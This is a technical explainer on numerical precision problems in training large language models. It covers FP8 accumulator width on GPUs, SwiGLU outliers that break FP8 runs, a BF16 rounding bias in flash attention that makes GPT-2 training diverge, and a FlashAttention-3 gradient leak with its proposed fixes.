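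DeepSeek tested its FP8 scheme by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the BF16 loss. But the scheme also included finer scale factors, one for every 128 activations, so the result doesn't show how much harm the 14-bit totals would have done alone.

### What others measured

Two independent measurements agree with DeepSeek's. PyTorch's *Some Matrix Multiplication Engines Are Not As Accurate As We Thought* describes a test on an H100 that sets the last few bits of each FP32 output to zero and checks whether the final result changes. Setting up to ten bits to zero had no effect, so those ten were already zero, which leaves 13 of FP32's 23 stored fraction bits.

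Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, tested precision with sums that only a sufficiently wide accumulator gets right. They added two tiny equal numbers to 1 and made them larger until the result changed. On the FP8 units this happened at 2⁻¹³, which again indicates 13 digits. They then built software models of eleven NVIDIA GPUs, compared them with the real chips on up to ten million random inputs, and corrected the models until the results matched bit for bit. Random inputs can reveal quirks that hand-made tests miss because nobody has thought of them.

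Both studies also found that the format and the chip don't fully determine the precision. An H100 has two routes for FP8 products. One instruction uses the 8-bit matrix units, with 13 digits after the point. Another converts the inputs to FP16 and uses the 16-bit units, for which Khattak and Mikaitis measured 25. A programmer may not know which one runs. Programmers normally adjust the number of warps (groups of 32 threads) for speed, but in PyTorch's test, changing it to two made the compiler switch to the 16-bit route. A larger block size can also be faster, but in this kernel it affects precision because the total moves to FP32 less often.

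An engineer who knows the width can work out what is safe. Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler (2026), in *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need*, build 64-bit matrix products out of many low-precision ones, which works only if every partial sum is exact. For whole-number inputs no larger than r, it is enough that

K · r² ≤ Λ

where Λ is the limit up to which the accumulator handles whole numbers exactly. For FP32, Λ is 2²⁴. E4M3 can hold every whole number up to 16, so with r = 16 an FP32 total stays exact for up to 65,536 products. With 14 bits, Λ is 2¹⁴ and the guarantee ends at 64.

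NVIDIA's documentation contained a hint of this limit. In a PyTorch forum thread, *What does the `use_fast_accum` option do in `torch._scaled_mm`*, a user asked about a setting that had made FP8 matrix multiplications noticeably faster. The reply quoted the manual for the cuBLAS library, which says that this "fast accumulation" is less accurate because it does not periodically move intermediate results to a higher precision. A careful reader could infer that the accumulator is narrower than FP32, but not by how much. The option is off by default in cuBLAS, but DeepSeek found that a few FP8 frameworks turned it on.

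Newer chips have removed this limit. On the B200, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, Khattak and Mikaitis measured 25 digits after the point for FP8 products, more than the 23 that FP32 stores. The same FP8 configuration therefore computes more precisely on a B200 than on an H100, and a kernel tested only on a B200 may lose precision on an H100. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends the measurements to AMD's GPUs, where documentation is also lacking.

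### A run that failed after 200 billion tokens

In the other case, the adders were wide enough. *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2025, first posted in September 2024) describes training the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on 256 of Intel's Gaudi2 accelerators. Gaudi chips always accumulate FP8 products in FP32, according to *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025), which compares them with Hopper. The FP8 run still diverged after about 200 billion of a planned 2 trillion tokens.

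The team traced the failure to SwiGLU, the activation function in the model's feed-forward modules. An activation function turns a neuron's weighted inputs into its output. A SwiGLU neuron has two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, and for an input x it computes

SwiGLU(x) = (x·w₁)(x·w₂) σ(x·w₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to 1 for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z. When x·w₂ is large and positive, the output is therefore roughly the product of x·w₁ and x·w₂. If the two vectors point in unrelated directions, an input that makes one factor large usually leaves the other small. If they point the same way, both become large together. With w₁ = w₂, an input for which x·w₁ is 10 gives about 100, and one three times as large gives about 900. Older activation functions such as ReLU grow only in proportion to their input.

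Fishman and colleagues argue that training pushes the vectors into line. Their argument assumes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and inputs large enough that σ is nearly flat. Once training has settled, the gradient and the penalty must balance for each vector, which gives

w₁ = A w₂ and w₂ = A w₁

with the same symmetric matrix A in both equations. They conclude that w₁ must equal w₂ or −w₂. That last step overlooks a case. If A simply swaps two coordinates, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1) satisfy both equations, yet they are perpendicular. So the argument shows that the vectors can end up aligned, but not that they have to.

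The measurements are more convincing. In a neuron that produced outliers, w₁ and w₂ were almost uncorrelated early in training. Their correlation rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, while both vectors grew longer. The FP8 loss diverged around the end of that period.

The scale factors were too large for the sudden outliers. To save time, the training code used delayed scaling, which sets the factor from the largest values in earlier steps. Suppose the largest recent value was 10. The code then multiplies by 44.8, so that 10 becomes 448, the maximum of E4M3. If a value of 40 then appears, it is scaled to 1,792, and a conversion that clips it to 448 turns the original 40 into 10. BF16 has a wide enough range to hold such a value without clipping.

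To isolate the cause, the team kept only the output of SwiGLU in BF16 and left the other matrix products in FP8. This run stayed close to the BF16 run, which ruled out the attention and normalization layers as the cause. But it lost part of the speed gain from FP8, so the team also built Smooth-SwiGLU. This method finds the largest value in each channel (the outputs of one neuron) at the current step, scales the channel to fit the range of FP8 before conversion, and reverses the scaling after the next layer. Apart from rounding, it computes the same function as SwiGLU. The speeds in the table are for eight Gaudi2 devices.

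| Setup | Samples per second | Gain over BF16 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 12.65 | – | Converges |
| FP8 | 17.34 | 37% | Diverges |
| FP8, SwiGLU output in BF16 | 16.07 | 27% | Converges |
| FP8 with Smooth-SwiGLU | 16.89 | 34% | Converges |

The model trained with Smooth-SwiGLU, which also kept the optimizer's running averages in FP8, matched the BF16 model on standard tests. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, it scored 68.4 per cent and the BF16 model scored 68.3. But the long runs all used one model, so they don't show when the same thing would happen in a larger one.

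### Why short tests passed

The longest FP8 training run in earlier research had covered 100 billion tokens, and in Fishman's run the correlation began to rise steeply only after 125 billion. A shorter run would have looked sound because nothing was wrong yet. Testing the kernels separately would not have revealed the problem either, because they all worked as designed. It came from weight values that arose only after long training. To catch it, a test would have had to cover about a tenth of the full run.

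Starting the test from a well-trained model doesn't solve this problem. The developers of Apertus, a family of open language models, switched the 8-billion-weight version to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training became 26 per cent faster and the loss rose by only about 0.01. Training stayed stable for 300 billion tokens, but then the loss climbed substantially and the team returned to the state before the switch. SwiGLU is probably only one source of such instability. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reviews evidence that related activation functions and normalization placed before each module also amplify outliers.

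Later FP8 schemes give each small block of numbers its own scale factor, computed from the current values, so an outlier reduces the precision of only the other numbers in its block. DeepSeek-V3, which also uses SwiGLU, was an early example. Blackwell chips do this scaling in hardware, and NVIDIA gives the block size for FP8 as 32 numbers. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that such a scheme also worked for Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, whose loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of a BF16 baseline over 900 billion tokens. Its developers still monitored every operation in every layer for signs of numerical problems during the run.

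Four-bit training has again raised the question of how long a test must be. In *FP4 All the Way*, Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues trained models mostly in FP4, with a scale factor for every 16 numbers. They trained on up to 200 billion tokens, about as many as their FP8 run had processed when it broke down. *PowLU* (2026) still identifies SwiGLU as a source of values too large for FP8 and FP4, and proposes a replacement that grows more slowly.

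## A rounding bias in attention that makes GPT-2 training diverge

BF16 has enough range for the outliers that broke the FP8 run, but it rounds coarsely. This is usually harmless because rounding moves about as many numbers up as down, so most of the errors cancel. They did not cancel in the runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that diverged when users combined BF16 with flash attention. In October 2025, Qiu and Yao traced the divergence to the rounding of a single matrix product.

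Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure with an ordinary configuration. They trained a 12-layer model with AdamW, raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps, and clipped gradients with a norm above 1. They used four NVIDIA A100 GPUs and 524,288 tokens per step, with the forward pass in BF16 and the backward pass in FP32. The loss exploded at around step 7,000, after about 3.7 billion tokens. Their findings also held on NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and Huawei's Ascend 910B, so a quirk of one chip could not be the cause.

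### How flash attention saves memory

An attention layer compares queries with keys to produce a matrix of scores S. Softmax turns the scores into weights P, and the output is O = PV, where V holds the values. The layer does this in several parallel heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer, and each outputs 64 numbers per token. For a text of 1,024 tokens, O therefore has about 65,000 entries per head, while P has about a million. Ordinary attention spends much of its time moving P in and out of the GPU's main memory.

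Flash attention never stores P. It loads the keys and values in blocks into the chip's small, fast memory and adds each block's contribution to running totals. Softmax complicates this because it needs the largest score in the row. It raises e to the power of each score, which would overflow for large scores, so the program first subtracts the largest score m from all of them. The subtraction multiplies every term by e⁻ᵐ, which cancels when the program divides by the sum.

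With blocks, the program doesn't know the largest score until the end, so it uses the largest so far and corrects the totals later. Suppose the first block has scores 1 and 3, with values v₁ and v₂. The program subtracts 3, and its totals are

sum of weights: e⁻² + e⁰ = 1.135

output: 0.135v₁ + v₂

The next block has a score of 4, with value v₃. The program multiplies both totals by e³⁻⁴ = 0.368 and then adds the new term with weight e⁰ = 1:

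sum of weights: 0.418 + 1 = 1.418

output: 0.050v₁ + 0.368v₂ + v₃

Dividing the output by 1.418 gives what ordinary softmax would have given for the whole row.

The backward pass recomputes the weights block by block. It also needs a number δ for each token. Raising one score increases that token's weight at the expense of all the others, so the gradient of a score depends on whether its token is more or less useful than the average. If dPⱼ is the gradient for weight j, then

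dSⱼ = Pⱼ(dPⱼ − δ), where δ = Σ Pⱼ dPⱼ

Computing δ in this form requires a whole row of P. Flash attention uses a shortcut. Since dPⱼ is the product of the output's gradient dO with the value vⱼ,

δ = Σ Pⱼ(dO · vⱼ) = dO · Σ Pⱼvⱼ = dO · O

For all tokens at once, δ = rowsum(dO ∘ O), where ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and rowsum adds up each row. This takes only 64 products per token and uses the output O, which the GPU stores anyway. The two formulas for δ agree in exact arithmetic, but the forward pass rounds O to BF16 before storing it, so even an FP32 backward pass computes δ from rounded values.

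### Narrowing the failure down

The failure does not occur in every run. Qiu and Yao cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which about 10 per cent of GPT-2 runs diverged in pure BF16 and none in TF32, a format with three more significant bits. A modified run might therefore avoid diverging by chance. Replaying the failed run's batches each time rules out differences in the data, but it does not fix the order of additions in every sum, so runs could still vary.

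They then changed one thing at a time. To save time, they watched the loss and also the spectral norm of the weights, which is the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. This norm grew abnormally in runs that were about to fail.

They first set the block size to the full length of the text, so that flash attention handled each row in one piece. Training still failed, which ruled out the blocks and the repeated correction of the totals, the most intricate part of the algorithm and a likely source of the fault. From then on, they could use a simpler program without blocks.

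The spectral norm had jumped in the attention of the second layer. The run failed when only that layer used flash attention and the other eleven used ordinary attention. It trained normally when the second layer used ordinary attention and the other eleven used flash attention. Flash attention in the second layer was therefore necessary and sufficient for the failure, at least in this model and with this data.

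Replacing the shortcut for δ in that layer with the longer formula, which uses P instead of the stored output O, made training stable, so the fault was not in the rest of the backward pass. The shortcut computes δ from dO and O. Recomputing O in FP32 during the backward pass also stabilized training, as did computing it in FP32 during the forward pass while everything else stayed in BF16, so the error had to be in O.

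Six of the layer's 12 heads had query weights with a spectral norm above 4, while the other six were below 2.7. Computing O in higher precision for just the six heads with the larger norms was enough to stabilize training. This shows that the other heads could safely stay in BF16, but not that all six were faulty. Qiu and Yao then examined head 8, which had the largest norm. They found that the only step in computing O that had to run in FP32 was multiplying the values by the weights, before the division by the sum.

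### Why the rounding leans one way

Before that division, the token with the largest score has a weight of exactly e⁰ = 1, and so does any token that ties with it. In BF16, a token that nearly ties also gets a weight of 1, because any weight above about 0.998 rounds to 1. Attention sinks are a common source of such weights. These are tokens, often the first in the text, that get high scores from many other tokens.

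A weight of 1 leaves a value unchanged, so the product still has only eight significant bits, followed by zeros. The sum of two such numbers with the same sign can need a ninth bit, which BF16 cannot store. The sum then lies exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers. The usual rule for ties rounds up about as often as down, so this alone would do no harm. But other tokens with much smaller weights also add to the sum. If their values have the same sign, they push it slightly past the halfway point, always in the same direction.

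Qiu and Yao followed one such addition shortly before the loss exploded. The running sum for one entry of the output was −2.40712. It consisted of −2.40625, a BF16 number, and a residue of about −0.00087 from other tokens. The next token had a weight of 1 and a value of −2.296875. Without the minus signs, the addition in binary is

1.00110100000111000101110 × 2 (2.40712)

plus 1.00100110000000000000000 × 2 (2.296875)

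equals 10.01011010000111000101110 × 2

which is 1.001011010000111000101110 × 4 (4.70399)

BF16 stores seven binary digits after the point, here 0010110. The dropped digits start with 1 and contain at least one more 1, so they are worth more than half a unit in the last stored place. The GPU therefore rounds the magnitude up to 1.0010111 × 4 and stores −4.71875 instead of −4.70399, an error of −0.01476.

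The residue determines which way the sum rounds. Without it, the sum would be −4.703125, exactly halfway between −4.6875 and −4.71875, and the rule for ties would round it to −4.6875. A preprint by Qiu and Yao omits the residue from this example but still rounds to −4.71875, which is wrong under the rule it quotes. The conference version includes the residue, which the explanation depends on.

When the ninth bit is 0, BF16 can store the sum of the two large values exactly and rounding removes only the residue. With the same residue, that error would be +0.00087. If both cases are equally common, the average error is

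(−0.01476 + 0.00087) / 2 ≈ −0.007

so the stored outputs are too negative on average. In the entry that Qiu and Yao examined, nearly all the values were negative, which is why the residue had the same sign as the large terms. Weights below 1 cause no such bias. A product like 0.368 × 2.296875 has an irregular string of digits beyond the eighth, so the dropped part can be anything from nothing to almost a full unit, and the errors largely cancel.

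According to Qiu and Yao, the GPU keeps the product's running sum in FP32 and rounds only the result. Each entry therefore undergoes only one such rounding per product. The errors become dangerous when they have the same sign in many entries, at many tokens and in step after step.

### From a rounding error to an explosion

When the output is too negative, the error in δ can go either way, because computing δ involves multiplying the output by dO, which can have either sign. At the token they examined most closely, Qiu and Yao found that two of the head's 64 features caused most of the error. In both, dO and the rounding error were negative, so their product was positive and δ came out too large. Entries of dO were around a millionth in size, and the largest rounding errors were around a hundredth. Qiu and Yao saw the same match of signs at other tokens. They do not explain why the signs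 match, although their account depends on it, because the errors in δ would otherwise tend to cancel.

Suppose δ is too large by ε. By the formula for dSⱼ, the gradient of every score is then too small by Pⱼε. A query's gradient is the sum of its score gradients, each multiplied by the corresponding key, so its error is ε times the weighted average of the keys. The layer makes queries by multiplying each token's input x by a weight matrix W. The error in the gradient of W, up to a constant factor, is therefore

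Σ ε · (average key)ᵀ x

with one term for each token. Every term is a matrix built from just two vectors, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. If these matrices pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would grow slowly, as in a random walk: 10,000 steps of length 1 in random directions lead only about 100 away from the start. But if they all point the same way, the distance is 10,000.

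In the failing run, the matrices were similar. Qiu and Yao compared the matrix for token 50 at step 6,610 with the one for token 718 at step 6,619 and found matching columns at the same input features. They also summed ε over all tokens between steps 6,580 and 6,680, and the running total stayed positive, so the rounding errors kept pushing W in roughly the same direction. Gradient clipping was on throughout, but it does not change a gradient's direction.

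As the pushes accumulated, the spectral norm of W and the size of the activations grew until the loss exploded. The number of rows with tied maxima had begun to rise before that. This fits the vicious cycle that Qiu and Yao propose, in which damaged weights lead to more errors, but it is only a correlation. Their close measurements cover about a hundred steps near the end, so they document the failure under way better than its beginning.

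### Removing the ties

If tied maxima cause the bias, training should become stable when no weight is exactly 1. To avoid such weights, Qiu and Yao changed the number that the program subtracts from the scores, which does not affect the result of softmax. If two or more scores share a row's maximum and it is positive, their version subtracts β times that maximum, with β between 2 and 8. If the shared maximum is negative, it subtracts nothing. It handles rows with a single maximum as before.

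For a row with scores 3, 3 and 1 and with β = 2, the program subtracts 6 rather than 3:

| Score | Weight before division, standard | Weight before division, modified | Final weight, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.0498 | 0.468 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0498 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 0.1353 | 0.0067 | 0.063 |

In exact arithmetic the two versions are the same function. In BF16, the products with 0.0498 have irregular final digits, and the bias disappears.

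Simpler changes don't work as well. Subtracting a small extra constant from every row would give the top token the same weight each time, say 0.9. BF16 cannot store 0.9 exactly and would round it in the same direction every time. Because the values often share a sign, this would bias the output again. Applying β to every row could make the program divide by zero. If the largest score were 110 and β were 2, the largest weight would be e⁻¹¹⁰, which is too small even for FP32, so every weight in the row would become zero, and so would their sum, which is the divisor. Limiting the change to rows with ties makes this less likely but still possible, since a tied maximum could also be that large.

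The modified attention kept the small GPT-2 model stable for 600,000 steps, about 85 times as long as the original run lasted. Qiu and Yao repeated this run with Muon, a newer optimizer, and it was stable too. The modified attention also kept a larger GPT-2 model stable, for 100,000 steps according to their text, although the published loss curve ends at 10,000. Standard flash attention failed in all three settings.

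These runs are strong evidence that the rounding bias causes the divergence, because the change affects only rounding. It should have made no difference if the cause had been the data, the learning rate or the architecture. The runs support the later steps of the explanation less directly, since removing the bias at its source would stop the explosion whether or not the errors accumulate exactly as Qiu and Yao describe.

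### What the explanation adds to the cure

The users' workarounds, FP32 and ordinary attention, were based on knowledge of what each setting does. However, both slowed training, and neither showed which property of FP32 or ordinary attention prevented the divergence.

Knowing why training diverges lets a user avoid the extra computation of using FP32 everywhere. They can keep BF16 and either change a few lines of softmax or compute one product in FP32.

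The explanation also shows that ordinary attention is safe because of how it computes δ, not because its output is more accurate. Ordinary attention in BF16 rounds its output too, but it has the matrix P in memory and its backward pass computes δ from P, so the rounding error in the output never enters δ. If an engineer sped up ordinary attention by computing δ from the stored output instead, the failure could return. The two formulas are mathematically equivalent, and a test comparing them on random inputs would probably pass, because random scores rarely tie and random values have mixed signs. An engineer who knew only that ordinary attention is safe would have no reason to suspect the change.

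Understanding the mechanism also helps engineers choose what to monitor. The loss showed no sign of trouble until late in the run, but they can count tied maxima or track the spectral norm of each head.

Qiu and Yao also suggest why some existing remedies work. Many newer models use QK normalization, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them. They think this makes the error matrices less alike, so that rounding errors no longer add up in one direction. They propose the same explanation for gated attention, which adds a learned gate to the attention layer, but they did not test either idea. QK normalization also limits the growth of attention scores, which can destabilize training even without rounding bias, so its success is not in itself evidence for their explanation.

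### How far the result reaches

Qiu and Yao analysed one failure in a small model and do not claim that their explanation applies to other architectures, larger models or FP8. They did look for the same conditions in Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger open model. With the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" as input, they found tied maxima, and the corresponding columns of the error matrices for "brown" and "fox" pointed in almost exactly the same direction. They stress that this does not mean Llama would fail in BF16. The finding suggests that these conditions are not sufficient for failure, since they occur in a model that finished its training. Whether a run fails may depend on how often ties occur, or on the unexplained match of signs between dO and the rounding errors.

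Engineers still cannot calculate from a new configuration whether this fault will appear. They know from the explanation which quantities to measure, but the values come from weights that only exist once the run is well under way.

The method of finding the cause may be easier to reuse than the result. Qiu and Yao recommend replacing one operation after another with a more precise version until the failure disappears, then looking for why the errors add up, and finally examining the arithmetic for a bias. This took them at least eight modified versions of the run, which is practical when a run fails within 7,000 steps on four GPUs. It would take far more compute for a failure that appears only after 25 billion tokens, as one did with FlashAttention-3, a later version of the algorithm.

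## Attention gradients that go wrong after 25 billion tokens

The FlashAttention-3 (FA3) failure also came from rounding in attention, but a bias in the forward pass was only part of the cause. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) describes training a model with 450 million weights on 50 billion tokens, using BF16 and FA3 on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs.

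For the first 25 billion tokens, the loss and the gradient norm looked normal. The norm was still 0.36 after 23 billion tokens, then passed 10 just before 30 billion and reached 376 after 33.6 billion. No value became NaN, so the run continued to the end. Its final loss was 1.866, while an otherwise identical run with attention in FP32 reached 1.665. The gap of 0.2 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms) means that the model typically gave the correct token 18 per cent less probability. The failed run had already reached a loss of 1.870 after 12.6 billion tokens, so the remaining three quarters of its training produced a net improvement of only 0.004.

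### Changing only the backward pass

Layers 5 and 11 of the model's 24 looked suspicious. Their attention scores had grown to tens of thousands, and almost every token put nearly all of its attention on a single token. But large scores can also produce large gradients that are correct, so this was not yet evidence of an arithmetic error.

Chen and colleagues therefore froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and ran it on eight documents. They recomputed the attention backward pass of those two layers in FP32 and changed nothing else. The loss and every attention output stayed bit-for-bit identical, but the median gradient norm of the whole model fell from 5,354 to 18, so nearly all of the gradient had been numerical error. The same test on a checkpoint from 27.3 billion tokens, before the norm passed 10 in training, reduced the median norm from 37 to 2.3.

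Harmless drift between runs could not explain the difference, because the weights, data and forward results were identical. The test also takes less compute than Qiu and Yao's repeated training runs, since it needs only a saved checkpoint and a few backward passes.

### A multiply-add that rounds only once

One cause was in the forward pass. Softmax subtracts the largest score m from every score x, so that the top token gets a weight of exactly 1. The kernel must also multiply the scores by a constant a, and to save an instruction it does both at once:

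xa − ma

It first computes ma and rounds it. It then uses a fused multiply-add, which subtracts the rounded ma from the exact product xa and rounds only the result. For the top token, x equals m, so the result should be 0, but it is the rounding error of ma instead.

This hardly matters for ordinary scores. The kernel works with powers of 2 instead of e, so a score of 10 becomes 14.4, and the error is less than a millionth. A score of 50,000 becomes about 72,000, where neighbouring FP32 numbers are 0.0078 apart. The error can then reach 0.0039, so the top weight can be as high as 1.0027 or as low as 0.9973 instead of 1. This error would cancel if the kernel used the same weight throughout, but FA3 multiplies the values by the weight rounded to BF16 and uses the FP32 weight in the sum it divides by.

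PyTorch's developers had known about this hazard since 2024. *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, a post on their forum, describes a program that subtracts a product from itself and takes the exponential. The result should be 1, but the compiled program gave infinity. The post proposes turning off fused multiply-adds in most kernels. A reply objects that the instruction is fine and the mistake is to expect zero when only one of the two products has been rounded. Because the reports involved extreme scores, the developers of FlashAttention-2 made the fix an option that is off by default. According to Chen and colleagues, the fix was never added to FlashAttention-3.

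In the failing model, the attention scores had become extreme. When layer 11 processed one book, the attention output was off by only 0.2 per cent, which BF16 rounding alone can cause, so a test of outputs would have passed. But the query gradient was about 100 times too large. As in the GPT-2 case, the backward pass computes δ from the stored output, so δ was wrong too. Across 127 documents, the error in δ typically accounted for about 98 per cent of the error in layer 11's query gradient at that checkpoint.

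The fix is to subtract before multiplying, since m − m is exactly 0. When Chen and colleagues retrained the model with this change, the blow-up disappeared. The gradient norm never passed 10, and the loss ended at 1.679.

Training was stable with the repaired kernel, but its query gradients were still wrong. On attention inputs saved from the failed run, their error was 219 per cent of their true size, down from 773 per cent before the repair. In the repaired training run, the typical score in layer 11 still reached about 49,000, compared with 7 in the FP32 run.

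The remaining error was too small to show up in the gradient norm. When a token puts nearly all its attention on one other token, a small change in its query barely changes its attention weights, so the true query gradient is close to zero. An error twice as large as that gradient is still tiny next to the gradient of the whole model. In the frozen-model test, correcting only the stored outputs had already brought the norm down to 20, close to the 18 of the FP32 backward pass.

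### Why the score gradient must sum to zero

The remaining error comes from rounding in the backward pass. The gradient of score j is dSⱼ = Pⱼ(dPⱼ − δ), where δ = Σ Pⱼ dPⱼ and the weights Pⱼ sum to 1. Adding up a row therefore gives

Σ dSⱼ = Σ Pⱼ dPⱼ − δ Σ Pⱼ = δ − δ = 0

Adding the same vector b to every key changes all the scores in a row by the same amount, which softmax ignores. The query gradient should therefore depend only on how the keys differ from one another. The zero sum guarantees this. If α is the constant that scales the scores, the query gradient is

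dq = α Σ dSⱼ kⱼ

and shifting every key by b adds αb Σ dSⱼ, which is zero.

FA3 rounds each dSⱼ to BF16 before it multiplies by the keys. Each rounded number tⱼ is within 0.4 per cent of the right value, but together they usually leave a small remainder ρ = Σ tⱼ. Let k̄ be the average key, weighted by attention. Then the kernel computes

α Σ tⱼkⱼ = α Σ tⱼ(kⱼ − k̄) + αρk̄

The first term is the correct gradient, apart from ordinary rounding. The second, which Chen and colleagues call the leak, should not exist. Summing the products in FP32 cannot remove the leak, because the numbers being multiplied are already wrong.

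In one example, four keys receive equal attention. Each key has two coordinates, and the first is 65,536 for all of them.

| Key | Coordinates | Exact score gradient | After rounding to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (65,536, 0) | 1 + 3/1,024 | 1 |
| 2 | (65,536, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | (65,536, 2) | −3/1,024 | −3/1,024 |
| 4 | (65,536, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0 | −3/1,024 |

Only the first entry changes. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so 1 + 3/1,024 rounds down to 1. With α = 1/8, the first coordinate of the query gradient should be 0, because all the keys agree there. The kernel gets

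1/8 × (−3/1,024) × 65,536 = −24

The second coordinate is about −0.126 either way. The error is therefore about 190 times as large as the entire true gradient. Because every input and the stored output are exact, no fix to the forward pass could have prevented it.

### Why the leak grows late in training

The leak is proportional to the average key, while the true gradient depends on the differences between keys. For a row with two keys, Chen and colleagues derive an upper limit for their ratio:

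leak / true gradient ≤ (1/128) × (length of k̄ / distance between the keys)

If the keys are ten times as far from the origin as from each other, the leak can be up to 8 per cent of the gradient. If they are a thousand times as far, it can be nearly eight times the gradient. These figures are worst cases. This rounding alone causes no leak in a row with exactly two keys, because the two score gradients are equal and opposite and still sum to zero after rounding. A nonzero sum requires at least three keys, as in the example.

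How sharply attention focuses on one key matters in the real kernel, though it does not appear in this limit. FA3 computes δ from an output stored in BF16, and the resulting error also contributes to the remainder. As attention concentrates on one key, the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the error's contribution does not. The average key also approaches the full length of that key.

At 33.6 billion tokens, the numbers in layer 11's keys had a typical size of 240, compared with 3 in the FP32 run. In 99.4 per cent of the rows, one token received more than 99.9 per cent of the attention. The FP32 run had no such rows. Larger keys increase the error, and the matched runs indicate that the error in turn makes the scores grow. By 23.1 billion tokens, when the training charts still looked healthy, the error in layer 11's query gradient was already 4.5 times the size of the gradient. Chen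 and colleagues report no earlier measurements of the gradient error, so their evidence for the feedback is stronger than their evidence for how it began.

Tests on random inputs miss this because random keys usually average close to zero. In a suite of 58 synthetic cases, some with all the keys shifted together, FA3's median error in the query gradient was 0.26 per cent and its worst was about 4,800 per cent.

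Testing the kernel on inputs from a real training run would not necessarily have exposed the fault. On data from the FP32 run at 33.6 billion tokens, FA3 was as accurate as the attention kernel in cuDNN, another NVIDIA library. The extreme keys arose only in runs that had trained with inaccurate gradients, so a team that collected its test data from a trusted reference run would have approved the kernel.

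The zero sum makes a much better test possible, and it requires no training. The test sets one coordinate of every query to zero and adds the same constant to that coordinate of every key. The scores and the output stay identical to the last bit, and the query gradient in that coordinate should be exactly zero. With a constant of 65,536, FA3 returned 665, and the version with the repaired forward pass returned 666.

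On the inputs saved from the failed run, FlashAttention-2 made the same errors as the unrepaired FA3. Fused kernels from cuDNN and PyTorch had errors of about 220 per cent, similar to the repaired FA3, while PyTorch's slower unfused attention stayed below 0.4 per cent.

### Restoring the sum

Chen and colleagues propose a correction called GProj, short for gauge projection. It takes the remainder ρ and removes it from the rounded score gradients in proportion to the attention weights. If rⱼ are the weights as rounded to BF16 and m is their sum, it replaces tⱼ with

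tⱼ − (ρ/m) rⱼ

These numbers sum to ρ − (ρ/m)m = 0. Dividing by m is necessary because the rounded weights don't add up to exactly 1. In the four-key example, each weight is 1/4, so the correction adds 0.0007 to every entry. This makes the first coordinate of the gradient exactly 0 and changes the second by about half a per cent.

The same correction removes most of the harm from a wrong δ, because an error in δ changes each score gradient in proportion to its attention weight. But it cannot recover digits lost to rounding, so GProj also keeps the repaired forward pass.

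The kernel can correct the query gradients within its existing backward pass. The key gradients are harder to correct, because the kernel adds them up one block of keys at a time and can't compute a row's remainder until it has processed all the blocks, so GProj makes a second pass. This adds 4.7 per cent to the time of a training step, compared with 33 per cent for an optimized FP32 attention kernel. The measurement used texts of 4,096 tokens, and the overhead would grow with longer texts, where attention takes a larger share of the time.

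Chen and colleagues trained the model from scratch with each method, using the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. The table shows median gradient errors on inputs saved from the failed run, and scores after 33.6 billion tokens.

| Attention method | Query gradient error | Key gradient error | Final loss | Gradient norm first above 10 | Typical score, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
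| FA3 | 773% | 86% | 1.866 | 29.9 billion tokens | 51,057 |
| FA3 with key smoothing | – | – | 1.903 | 33.2 billion tokens | 17,272 |
| FA3, forward pass repaired | 219% | 13% | 1.679 | Never | 49,158 |
| GProj | 0.34% | 0.37% | 1.665 | Never | 7 |
| FP32 attention | 0.38% | 0.37% | 1.665 | Never | 7 |

The repaired FA3 and GProj have the same forward pass, so the difference in their scores must come from the backward pass. Their final losses differ by only 0.014. This gap is probably real, even though each method was run only once, because the GProj and FP32 runs stayed within about 0.001 of each other from 12.6 billion tokens onwards despite rounding differently. Nobody would have noticed the gap without a more accurate run to compare against.

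Key smoothing subtracts a document's average key from each of its keys before attention. This shrinks the leak but doesn't remove the remainder ρ. It delayed the blow-up by about 3 billion tokens, but the run ended with a higher loss than plain FA3. Chen and colleagues explain that when a token attends to a single key, the average that matters is that key, and subtracting the document's average doesn't remove it. This run also kept the faulty multiply-add, so it doesn't show how key smoothing would have performed with the repaired forward pass.

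They also tried the code that Qiu and Yao had released with their fix, which had worked for GPT-2, but stopped that run after 13.2 billion tokens because it had stalled. When several scores in a row nearly tie, the code subtracts twice the largest, which makes every weight in the row practically zero if that score is large. This model had larger scores than GPT-2, and large scores often nearly tie because BF16 numbers above 128 are at least 1 apart. By 12.6 billion tokens, about half the rows in the upper layers had practically zero weights, and their output was unrelated to the correct output.

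### Which models are at risk

The evidence comes from one small model with an unusual design, and no other group seems to have replicated the result yet. The model uses attention residuals, a recent scheme where each layer learns how much to take from the outputs of earlier layers. It does not use QK normalization, which would limit the size of its keys, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fault also occurs with that normalization.

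They also trained a more conventional model with 102 million weights in six runs, three at a normal learning rate and three at four times that rate. At the normal rate, the error in the model's gradient never exceeded 0.9 per cent in the regular checks. The runs at the higher rate became unstable, but recomputing the backward pass in FP32 at the peak of one of them changed the gradient norm only from 4,914 to 4,989, so the kernel did not cause that instability. Each run covered only about 260 million tokens, roughly a hundredth of what the larger model had processed before it visibly failed, so these runs do not show that conventional models are safe.

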